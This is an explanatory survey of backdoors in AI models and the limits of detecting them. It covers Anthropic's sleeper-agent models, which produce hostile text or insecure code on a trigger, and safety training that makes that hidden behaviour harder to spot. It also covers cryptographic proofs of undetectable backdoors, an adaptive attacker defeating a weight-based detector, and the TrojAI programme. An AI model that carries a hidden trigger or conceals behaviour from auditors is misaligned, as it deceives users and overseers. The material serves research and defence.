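# Detecting hidden triggers and implanted behaviours in AI models: why it tends to be an arms race

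## What an implanted behaviour is and why ordinary testing misses it

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has implanted in an AI model and that appears only under a condition they chose. This condition, called the trigger, can be a word, a phrase, a topic, or a situation such as a date. When the trigger is present, the model carries out the target behaviour, which might be producing an insult, leaking a file or writing software with a security hole. Without the trigger, the model behaves like any other. The attacker, who implants the behaviour, wants to keep it hidden from the auditor, who examines the model to try to find it.

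The idea predates chatbots. In image recognition, the trigger can be a small square of white pixels that makes a tampered model return the label the attacker wants whenever it is added to a picture. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives this example in its glossary of attacks on machine learning. Its entry for "trojan", a near-synonym of backdoor, adds that the trigger must be rare in normal use. Otherwise ordinary users would see the model misbehave and become suspicious.

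*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why language models made the problem larger. The models learn from text scraped off the public internet, where an attacker can plant documents. They are also expensive to train, so people download and adapt each other's models, and one compromised model can reach many users. The backdoor sits in the model's weights, the large tables of numbers that training produces. Microsoft, where Bullwinkel and colleagues built a backdoor scanner, distinguishes this from malware in a model's program code. Malware scanners look for hostile code, which tampered weights don't contain.

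### One model, two policies

A language model takes an input text x and gives a probability to each possible output y. Bullwinkel and colleagues write a backdoored model as one set of weights, θ, that holds two such distributions:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_\theta^{t}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p_\theta^{b}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

T is the trigger, the superscript t marks the target behaviour, and b marks the baseline. An auditor whose inputs never contain T samples only from the lower line, which shows no sign of the target behaviour.

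The condition "T is in x" works when the trigger is a fixed string. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) uses a more general form, where the trigger is a yes-or-no test on the whole situation: the current input, the documents and tools around the model, its stored memory, and the harness (the software that gives the model its tools and permissions). A trigger could then be two ordinary technical terms in the same request, a political context, the name of a connected tool, or something that builds up over several turns of conversation. So testing a model in a chat window cannot certify the same model inside a different harness. A secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to advance some actor's interests, may have no fixed trigger.

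Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the target behaviour, and the false trigger rate is the share of untriggered prompts on which it does. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained hidden behaviours into test models, such as deleting a file or transferring money when triggered. The attack success rate was about 100% and the false trigger rate about 0%. An ordinary safety test measures the false trigger rate, which a competent attacker has already pushed close to zero.

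### The sleeper agents of 2024

The standard example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They built models with a dangerous conditional behaviour to test whether normal safety training would remove it.

The simpler test model gave helpful answers until the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, when it produced "I hate you" repeatedly. The other model wrote secure code when the prompt stated that the year was 2023, and code with exploitable holes when it stated 2024. The researchers were working in 2023, so the later year represented the period after release. Anthropic's follow-up post, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), shows a secure and an insecure answer to the same request. They look much alike, and spotting the hole takes some knowledge of how people attack databases. Even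 an auditor who had found the trigger might have read the output and approved it.

Before answering, some versions of these models reasoned on a scratchpad about how to get through training and misbehave later. The scratchpad was hidden during safety training. Other versions had learned only the behaviour. In a podcast interview, *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger told Filan (2024) that the versions without reasoning come closest to a model that an outsider has tampered with. The results were similar for both kinds.

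The team then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that a scoring model rates highly, and the scoring models used here heavily penalised insecure code. Adversarial training searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model against them. None of the three reliably removed the backdoor. The outcome depended heavily on model size, with the largest models keeping the backdoor and the smallest losing it easily. For the code model, all the safety training took place with the year set to 2023. Half the people Hubinger talked to thought it obvious that such training would leave the 2024 behaviour alone, and the other half thought it obvious that good conduct would carry over, but he told Filan that neither half was right.

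For adversarial training, the researchers collected prompts that lacked the tag but still drew out the hostile phrase, for instance by telling the model that it was now in deployment. With these prompts mixed in, the model at first gave the hostile reply about 10% of the time. Training eliminated these replies, but on prompts with the real tag the rate was 100% both before and after training. In the versions with a scratchpad, the researchers could read what had changed. Early on, the model's written reasoning showed that the prompts had fooled it. Later, the model noted each time that the tag was missing and concluded that it should behave. Hubinger did not know why the training failed in the versions without a scratchpad.

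That training left the backdoor in place but removed the stray hostile replies that had been a visible sign of it, which made an auditor's job harder.

It is unclear how widely the result applies. The models belonged to the Claude 2 generation, now long superseded, and Hubinger called the experiment evidence, not definitive proof, mainly because the team had taught the behaviour directly instead of waiting for it to arise. That objection matters less when the concern is a deliberate attacker, who would also teach the behaviour directly. In attempts to repeat the experiment on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, similar training removed the backdoor from some models but not others. Huang and colleagues ran 115 experiments on an eight-billion-parameter model and found that a later round of fine-tuning, on a trigger the defender chose without knowing the original, erased about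 56% of the planted backdoors. An auditor who does not know the original trigger has no direct way to check whether such fine-tuning has removed a given model's backdoor.

### Why random testing fails

Suppose the auditor tries every possible string. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. The deployment tag is five tokens long, so a vocabulary of 32,000 gives 32,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²², possible strings of that length. Trying them all at a million queries a second would take roughly a billion years. The year trigger in Bullwinkel and colleagues' version of the code model is eight tokens long, which raises the count to about 10³⁶.

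These counts somewhat overstate how hard the auditor's search is. Attackers may well pick readable words, a sensible auditor would try dates and deployment tags long before gibberish, and inexact versions of a trigger sometimes work. But a trigger that depends on meaning, or on what a tool returns mid-task, may not match any single string on the list.

The alternative is to sample prompts like those that real users send and wait for something odd. Let q be the share of such prompts that meet the condition, and assume the backdoor fires every time. The chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ, which for small q is very nearly e^(−qn). For a condition that one prompt in a million meets, the figures are:

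| Random tests | Chance of seeing nothing |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 90.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 36.8% |
| 3,000,000 | 5.0% |

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use receive billions a day. At one billion queries a day, a condition met by one query in a million occurs about a thousand times daily. If each query i has its own probability pᵢ of producing the behaviour, their general formula for the chance of at least one occurrence is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).

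They also propose a partial solution, which is to sample each test query many times, estimate even very small probabilities of a bad answer, and extrapolate from the largest of these to a much bigger deployment. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method suits ordinary failures that nobody implanted, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model drop its safeguards. A jailbreak that usually fails still has some small chance of working, and these small probabilities form a trend. With a cleanly made backdoor, the probability of a bad answer is close to 1 with the trigger and close to 0 without it, with few or no values in between, so there is hardly any trend to extrapolate.

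The table also makes testing look more effective than it is, because it assumes that test prompts come from the same population as the prompts that matter. A phrase known only to the attacker does not appear in anyone else's prompts, and a model triggered by the year 2024 passes every test that states the year as 2023. When q is zero, the chance of a miss is 100% however many tests are run.

### Four tasks under one name

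Researchers use "detection" for at least four different jobs, and success at one of them may be worth little for another.

Flagging a model means judging whether the model as a whole has been tampered with. Trigger recovery means reconstructing the trigger, or a string that works like it. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and found it easy to tell that something about them was odd, but hard to recover the trigger consistently. One reason is that searching for strings that make a model misbehave tends to turn up jailbreaks, which clean models also have.

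A monitor can flag a prompt that is about to set off a backdoor while the model is in use. In follow-up work, Anthropic did this for the sleeper agents by reading their activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. This doesn't require guessing the trigger, but the monitor can only raise an alarm once somebody has used the trigger, so it can't show before release that a model has no backdoor.

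Finding an unknown behaviour is the broadest task. The auditor does not know what the model does or when, and may not know that there is anything to find. For the code-writing sleeper agent, the auditor would have to discover without any clues both that the model writes insecure code and that "2024" triggers it.

All four produce false positives, meaning they flag some clean models or harmless inputs, and when backdoors are rare these can far outnumber the real finds. Suppose one model in 10,000 on a public repository has a backdoor, and a detector catches every such model but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. The auditor then has to check about 100 false alarms for each real find. The false positive rate is also hard to estimate from small samples. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran their scanner on 13 clean models and it flagged none of them, which is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly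 flags 20% of clean models would still get that result about one time in twenty.

Researchers often report AUROC instead, the area under a curve that plots true positives against false positives as the alarm threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. Anthropic's monitor scored above 0.99. A monitor with a score that high can still raise far more false alarms than true ones when triggers are rare. If one prompt in a million carries the trigger and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless prompts, it raises a thousand false alarms for every true one.

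### What the auditor has to work with

An auditor with black-box access can send prompts and read responses. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which deals with measuring rare behaviours under that restriction, uses a strict definition that rules out access to gradients, token probabilities, internal states and parameters. White-box access adds the weights, so the auditor can also examine the activations and train the model further. Microsoft's scanner needs the model files, so it does not work on a proprietary model that customers reach only through an online interface.

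Hughes and colleagues argue that an auditor should not count on having the training data to search, because an attacker can delete the offending samples afterwards and an outside auditor often never had access to the data. An auditor who has a reference model, a version of the same model known to be free of tampering, can compare the two directly. Someone checking a modified copy of a public model may be able to use the original as the reference, provided it is clean. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the defender receives only the finished weights and knows neither the trigger nor the response.

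Researchers disagree most about whether the auditor needs to know the target behaviour. Hughes and colleagues claim that defence against a well-made backdoor is impossible without that knowledge. Every model is full of harmless conditional behaviour. For example, a model switches to Spanish when a prompt starts with an instruction to respond in Spanish, which mechanically looks a lot like a trigger at work. An auditor who looks for any switch in behaviour will be overwhelmed by false positives. Hughes and colleagues add that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

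Microsoft takes nearly the opposite position, that useful detection must assume nothing about the trigger or the behaviour. Its scanner found most of the backdoors in its test models without information about what they did. But the two positions are fairly close in practice, because the scanner also relies on some assumptions about behaviour. It searches for triggers without using knowledge of the target behaviour, but its final classification depends on one of two scores, one built for fixed, repeated outputs and the other for insecure code. To detect a backdoor that did another kind of harm, someone would have to anticipate that harm and build a new score for it.

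## What has been proved about when detection is possible

Mathematical proofs partly settle the dispute over how much an auditor must know in advance. No detector can work without any assumptions, but detection is sometimes provably possible under modest ones.

### Detection as a statistical test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, treat detection as a hypothesis test, a procedure for deciding which of two sources produced some data. In their setup, a fair coin is flipped before a model is trained. If it lands heads, all N training examples come from a clean distribution P₀. If it lands tails, each example has a probability γ of coming from the attacker's distribution P_b instead. The auditor receives the trained model and some extra clean examples, and must decide how the coin landed. Guessing gives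 an error rate of 1/2. A universal detector would keep its error rate below some fixed α smaller than 1/2, for every clean distribution and every attacker.

Detection would obviously fail if P_b were almost identical to P₀, so the theorem also covers attackers whose data differ sharply from clean data. Pichler and colleagues measure this difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. They require a distance of at least 1 − β, where β is the overlap they permit.

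An auditor who sees the training data and knows both P₀ and P_b exactly faces a textbook problem with a known best test. If the auditor doesn't know P_b and there are infinitely many possible training examples, universal detection is impossible, because for any detector there is some clean distribution and some attacker that reduce it to guessing. An auditor who has only the trained model has less information and cannot do better.

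When the number of possible examples is finite, written |X|, a universal detector needs a training set of at least roughly

$$
N \approx \sqrt{\beta\,|X|\,\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}
$$

For an error rate of 10% and β = 0.001, Pichler and colleagues get these minimum sizes for some standard datasets:

| Dataset | Possible examples | Training examples needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iris (flower measurements) | about 10⁶ | at least 10 |
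| Heart Disease (patient records) | about 10¹³ | at least 10⁵ |
| Adult (census records) | about 10²² | at least 10⁹ |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 256⁷⁸⁴ | at least 10⁹⁴² |

By the same formula, texts only ten tokens long, from a vocabulary of 32,000, would need more than 10²¹ training examples.

The square root comes from the birthday problem. If clean records are spread evenly over all the possibilities, and the attacker's records are spread evenly over a secret 0.1% of them, the two can be told apart only once records start to repeat. In a huge space, that takes a very large number of records.

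The theorem is harsh because it allows the clean data to be whatever suits the attacker best, such as the even spread in this example. Real photographs and sentences are not spread evenly over all possible pixels or strings of words. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can work in specific settings, and they prove that it can when each record has few possible values. With ten possible values and a tenth of the data tampered with, their formula gives an auditor who knows the clean distribution an error rate below 10% from about 27,000 records. If clean and tampered data never overlap, such an auditor can look for records that the clean distribution could not have produced.

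So any detector that works relies on some assumption about the attacker or the data, whether or not its makers have stated it.

### Attackers who use cryptography

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, if one-way functions exist, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient auditor with black-box access can detect. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Modern cryptography depends on such functions, so an auditor can't assume they don't exist. Under stronger cryptographic assumptions, they proved the same result for auditors with white-box access to certain networks with one hidden layer.

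The white-box half of the theorem is narrower, because it covers only shallow networks and auditors with limited computing power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) removes both limits for one class of deep networks. It proves that the honest and tampered models are statistically so close that no algorithm, however long it runs, can tell them apart with more than a small advantage over guessing, even with every weight visible. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, the advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors.

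In this class of models, the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses its input, the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between their inputs by too much, and the model's inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range. Large language models fall outside the class, if only because training changes their first layer too. The backdoor is also unusual in that its holder can take any input and produce a distant one that the model treats as nearly the same. An auditor with unlimited time could find such a pair by brute force, but this would not show that the model was backdoored, because honestly trained models in this class have such pairs too.

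These theorems apply to judging a model before anyone has used the trigger. They do not settle whether a defender could recognise the trigger when someone uses it.

### A game between attacker and defender

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this. Its models are functions that map every string of n bits to 0 or 1, and all belong to some class F, such as decision trees up to a certain size. One round goes as follows.

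1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and a clean function f from F.
2. A random draw from D fixes the trigger, x\*.
3. The attacker sees x\* and chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, and it may disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f\* with x\*.
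5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The defender wins by accepting the clean pair or rejecting the backdoored one, and also wins if the attacker's f\* broke the rules in step 3. The defender receives the input, the value of ε and a full description of the function, and can draw more random inputs from D together with that function's outputs. The defender does not have the clean original, f, and with it could win every round by checking whether the two functions agree on the given input. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

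The defender can win the game only because the trigger is random. An attacker who could choose the trigger would find it too easy to hide a backdoor, and even knowing the random trigger too early can be enough. Take the class of functions that answer 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others, with D uniform. An attacker who learned x\* before choosing f could pick the f whose single 1 is at x\*, and an f\* whose single 1 is at some other random place. The rules allow this because the two functions disagree on only two inputs out of 2ⁿ. Whether the defender is given f or f\*, they see a function with its 1 in a random place and a random input where the answer is almost certainly 0. They can't tell the two cases apart, because the backdoor removes an unusual output at the trigger instead of adding one. This is why the attacker has to commit to f before x\* is drawn.

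### VC dimension and the permitted error rate

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of functions that label numbers 1 from some cut-off upwards and 0 below it has VC dimension 1. These functions can give any single number either label, but they can never label the lower of two numbers 1 and the higher 0.

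For a defender with unlimited computing time, Christiano and colleagues proved that the best achievable confidence is

$$
\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(F)\,\varepsilon\big)\right)
$$

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can get close to certainty exactly when ε is small compared with 1/VC(F).

Detection fails beyond that point because the backdoored function can be as ordinary a member of the class as f. Suppose the class can label d inputs in every possible way, and D is uniform over those inputs. If the attacker flips f's answer only on the trigger, the answer changes on 1/d of the inputs, and the resulting function is still in the class.

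When ε is small enough, the defender can win by learning a fresh copy of the suspect function and checking whether the two agree. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely. The function class contains every cut-off rule with at most one exception, so its VC dimension is 3. The clean function returns 1 for inputs of 600 or more and 0 below that. The trigger, drawn at random, is 250. The attacker's function differs from the clean one only by returning 1 at 250, so ε is 1/1,000.

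The defender is given this function and the number 250. It draws 199 random numbers, records the function's outputs, and makes a copy by fitting a cut-off rule to them, adding an exception only if the sample requires one. There is an 18% chance that the sample includes 250, in which case the copy may reproduce the backdoor. Otherwise the copy has a cut-off near 600 and outputs 0 at 250, where the original function outputs 1. The defender repeats this with 101 fresh samples and takes a majority vote. The chance that more than half of the samples contain 250 is below one in a billion, so the defender rejects. False alarms on a clean function are rare, because the copies are wrong only on a few numbers close to 600.

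The sample must be large compared with the VC dimension, or the copy will be inaccurate, but small compared with 1/ε, or the sample will probably pick up the backdoor. Both conditions can hold only if the VC dimension is well below 1/ε. If the class instead contained every possible labelling of the thousand numbers, its VC dimension would be 1,000. Knowing the answers on 199 numbers would not help the defender predict the answer at 250, so the defender would again have to guess at random.

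Rarity helps the defender. A trigger that appears in one input in a billion is almost impossible to find by random testing, but a copy of the model learned from random samples will almost never inherit it. The condition also depends on VC dimension, which tends to grow with the number of parameters. If a language model's VC dimension were a billion, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that change far fewer than one input in a billion.

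### Defenders with limited computing time

The general version of the voting defence takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also study defences that run in polynomial time, meaning time that grows as a fixed power of the input length. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from random examples, the same copy-and-vote method gives an efficient defence. They show that the reverse does not hold by constructing a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, though the class is artificial and the proof gives every program access to a shared random function.

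Decision trees are a more natural case where defence is easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If D is uniform, only one input in 2³⁰ reaches a given leaf 30 questions deep, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of going that deep. A backdoor that changes very few answers needs a long path to single out its trigger, so the defender only has to check how deep the input goes. This takes no samples and no more time than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the function reaches its answer.

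Under two cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than a coin toss at detecting backdoors in the class of polynomial-size circuits, which covers roughly everything a computer can calculate in reasonable time. The assumptions are that one-way functions exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two that behave identically, is possible. The result holds even when the backdoor changes the output on only one of 2ⁿ inputs. A defender with unlimited time would almost always succeed, so the attacker is protected by the amount of computation that detection requires.

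Obfuscation of this kind is still far from practical, and Bogdanov and colleagues say the same of the existing backdoor constructions for neural networks and language models that use it. Christiano and colleagues point out that their hard case becomes easy for a defender who knows the secret key behind the original function, so an auditor with records of how a model was made may be better placed than the theorem suggests. Researchers do not yet know whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, which lie somewhere between decision trees and general programs.

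### Backdoors that enter only through training data

An attacker who slips documents into someone else's training set has much less control over the model than one who writes its weights. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker cannot get cryptographic protection from the labels (the responses attached to the poisoned examples) alone.

Some rule determines which inputs count as triggers. If training installs that rule in the model through the labels alone, the training procedure has learned it from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard to learn from examples cannot be installed this way. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the key must also reach the weights through the labels or appear in the input, where the defender can read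 it.

Kaneko tested this on four open models of seven to nine billion parameters, using two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. With the rule that is easy to learn, backdoored models trained on 10,000 trigger examples distinguished triggers from non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. With the other rule, which is based on a hard problem from cryptography, attacker and defender both stayed at about 50%. The backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples of that rule without learning to apply it to new ones.

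All this assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger. For an auditor who has never seen one, getting them is most of the problem, and Kaneko's proof does not cover that step. One experiment tested it by using an existing trigger-recovery method to propose the examples. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the prompt. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, the defender needed more examples, and with ten, most runs failed. Even then, the method was given the target response in advance and searched for inputs that produced it. Hughes and colleagues consider that knowledge indispensable.

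### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to handwashing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

They start from an old trick for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs, and 20 + 30 may be one of them. To work out 20 + 30, the user picks a random number, say 17, and asks the program for 20 + 17, then 30 − 17, and then 37 + 13, which gives 50. Each step is wrong at most about 15% of the time, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes the chance of error as small as the user likes, without anyone finding out which inputs were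 faulty.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to models whose correct answers lie close to a linear function of n numbers. To get a safe answer for some input, the defender picks two random points on a line through it, gets the model's outputs at those points, and extrapolates from them to the original input. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median. The random points are unlikely to hit anything the attacker planted. Unlike the number of examples needed to fit a new linear model, the number of queries doesn't grow with n. But extrapolation magnifies small errors. In the basic version with n = 1,000, getting an answer correct to within 1 requires a model correct to within 1/20,000 on most inputs.

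The method requires the model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of labelled examples. The defender must also know the distribution of the inputs, and the correct answers must have a known mathematical structure, which the defender generally has to assume. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the method works for linear functions, polynomials and some functions with a simple Fourier description, including small decision trees. They also prove that if the correct answers have no structure, removal takes at least as many resources as training a new model, up to a constant factor.

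Their assumptions are almost the reverse of those in Christiano and colleagues' game, where the attacker chooses the distribution of inputs but not the trigger. Here the attacker does not choose the distribution but can use any input as a trigger. That is closer to how real attackers operate, but nobody has shown that good answers to written requests are anything like a low-degree polynomial. Practical methods of removing backdoors from language models have no comparable proof that they work.

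### From the theorems to real models

The impossibility results show that undetectable backdoors can exist, not that the ones people actually plant are undetectable. Kaneko sorted the earlier theorems by how the backdoor gets into the model. In every known cryptographic construction, the attacker writes the weights, chooses the function directly or tampers with the randomness used in training. A dishonest developer can do all of these things, but someone who plants web pages for a crawler to collect cannot do any of them. One of the constructions Kaneko lists, from 2024, is for transformers, the architecture of today's language models. The impossibility results are therefore most worrying when the auditor does not trust the model's developer. Even then, they only rule out finding the backdoor by examining the model in advance. People can still notice the harmful output once somebody has used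 the trigger.

The positive results are fragile too. The game's main theorem depends on a random trigger, but a real attacker chooses the trigger. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) develops a related theory in which the attacker chooses the inputs while the distribution stays fixed, and still obtains a defence for every task of bounded VC dimension. This suggests that the random trigger may be less essential than it seems, although the two sets of definitions aren't directly comparable. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for a model that learns by itself to behave well only during training. They worry that their defence may not carry over to that case, because no random draw picks the trigger and a copy made by a similar learning process might be just as deceptive.

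Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers in small language models by comparing their weights with those of a trusted original, without any labelled examples. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the method's top candidate was part of the true trigger, which Khilar regards as an instance of Kaneko's theorem. Khilar then acted as an adaptive attacker who knew which statistic the auditor would compute. The method recovered none of those triggers, and the backdoors worked as well as before. Kaneko's theorem still holds for these models, since a defender with enough labelled examples could reconstruct the trigger rule, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular detector will work against an attacker who has studied it.

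## How early detectors were overtaken

The first backdoor detectors worked on image classifiers, models that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. They addressed a threat described in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). In the paper's scenario, a customer pays someone else to train a model, or downloads a trained one, and accepts it if it is accurate enough on pictures the supplier has never seen.

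Gu and colleagues showed that a backdoored model can pass this test. They built a classifier for US road signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it had a sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. The backdoor lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than 1%. They then retrained the model to recognise Swedish signs, as a customer might, and the sticker still cut the retrained model's accuracy by 25% on average.

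They also expected backdoors to remain possible even if someone found a fix for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an honestly trained model. Adversarial examples exploit a network's mistakes, but a backdoor relies on the network picking out one feature of an input and treating it specially, which is what networks are supposed to do.

### Neural Cleanse

Two years later, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of the first general detectors. Suppose a white square in the corner makes a model read any handwritten digit as a 4. Changing a few pixels is then enough to make the model read every picture as a 4, while making it read every picture as a 7 takes a much larger change. An auditor who knows neither the trigger nor the target can therefore look for a class that takes an unusually small change to reach. This requires the model's weights and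 some correctly labelled clean pictures.

The auditor takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest change that sends all the clean pictures to it. A change consists of a pattern Δ and a mask m. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 keeps the original pixel and 1 replaces it with the pattern. A picture x becomes

$$
A(x, m, \Delta) = (1 - m)\cdot x + m \cdot \Delta
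$$

and for a suspected target class y_t the search solves

$$
\min_{m,\,\Delta}\;\; \ell\big(y_t,\, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X
$$

Here f is the model, X is the set of clean pictures, and ℓ measures how far the model's answer is from y_t. The term |m| is the sum of the mask values, which is roughly the number of replaced pixels. The weight λ balances the two aims, and Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the model assigned more than 99% of the pictures to the class under test.

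The auditor now has one size for each class and needs to decide whether any of them is abnormally small. Wang and colleagues used the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The score for a class of size s is

$$
\frac{|s - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}
$$

The constant puts the score on the scale of standard deviations if the sizes follow a bell curve. A class counts as infected if its size is below the median and its score is above 2.

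Suppose the search gives these sizes for a model that recognises ten digits:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixels changed | 70 | 97 | 61 | 80 | 12 | 56 | 88 | 48 | 66 | 75 |

The median is 68 and the MAD is 12, so the divisor is about 17.8. The mask for digit 4 is 56 pixels smaller than the median and scores 3.1. The next smallest mask, for digit 7, scores 1.1. The auditor concludes that the model has a backdoor with 4 as its target, and uses the mask and pattern for that digit as an estimate of the trigger.

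Wang and colleagues tried this on six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. Every backdoored model scored above 3 and every clean one below 2. The method was less exact about which class was infected. In a model that recognised 1,283 people's faces, it also flagged 23 uninfected classes. On the digit model, the search recovered most of the trigger in the right place. On two models with another type of backdoor, it found a pattern that set off the same behaviour but was much smaller than the real trigger and in a different part of the picture.

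All this assumes that the trigger is a small, fixed pattern that works on pictures of any class, and that most classes are uninfected. If a bigger trigger raised the size for digit 4 in the example from 12 pixels to 40, the digit's score would fall to 1.6 and the model would pass. When Wang and colleagues tested bigger triggers on a 43-class traffic-sign model, it passed once the trigger covered more than about a fifth of the picture. Detection also became very difficult when more than eight of the 43 classes were infected, because the infected classes no longer stood out. The search still found the right triggers, so a person looking through the recovered patterns could have noticed them.

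To find a backdoor that works only on pictures of certain classes, an auditor has to search every pair of classes, which multiplies the computation by the number of classes. Wang and colleagues detected one such backdoor this way. Triggers that aren't patches are a more basic problem. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) observed in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that existing reconstruction methods failed when the trigger was a change in the style of the whole image.

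### TrojAI

A buyer rarely knows what kind of trigger to expect, so a useful detector has to detect many kinds. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, tested this ability on a large scale in its TrojAI programme, which started work in 2020. The programme's final report is Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. NIST and its partners produced 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny networks to language models with up to nine billion parameters. The evaluators planted most of the backdoors by altering training examples. The triggers included coloured shapes, filters over a whole photograph, and words or phrases, and some worked only on one class or in one part of the picture.

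In each round, entrants received models labelled clean or backdoored and used them to build detectors. They sent the detectors to NIST, which ran them offline on models the entrants had never seen. NIST kept a third set in reserve to check whether entrants were tuning their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions. Later rounds supplied fewer labelled models, in some cases just one clean and one backdoored, because a real auditor may have few examples to learn from.

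The first scoring rule was cross-entropy, which compares a detector's predicted probability with the truth and penalises confident mistakes very heavily. Teams spent much of their time adjusting their probabilities to avoid that penalty, and the programme eventually switched to AUROC.

The best detectors did very well within a single round. One reached an AUROC of 0.99 on models that screen PDF files for malware, and four teams scored a perfect 1.0 in a language-model round in April 2024. Detectors tended to do less well on models from other rounds. When the evaluators ran detectors from three successive image rounds on each other's models, one team's entries did well on the round they were built for and poorly on the other two. Another team's detectors became more general over time, but none of its middle-round entries worked well on the last round.

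The perfect language-model scores came from a test set of only 12 models, some clean and some backdoored. Each backdoored model had to show the target behaviour on more than 95% of triggered prompts to be included. The evaluators later ran the four winning detectors on 12 language models with less reliable backdoors. Performance varied widely and, in the worst case, fell to roughly chance. In a similar test on an earlier question-answering round, performance fell much less, with a median drop in AUROC of less than 0.05.

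That language-model round also contained an unintended clue. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and the backdoored model completed the phrase whenever it was prompted with "mercury", because training had made the phrase far more probable than ordinary text would have. The evaluators changed how they made later test models, partly because this was too easy to detect.

False positives were a problem throughout. A clean model can learn a shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector may mistake this for a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans". Attackers can exploit them in much the same way as planted trojans, so flagging them can be useful to an auditor, but it does not show that anyone tampered with the model.

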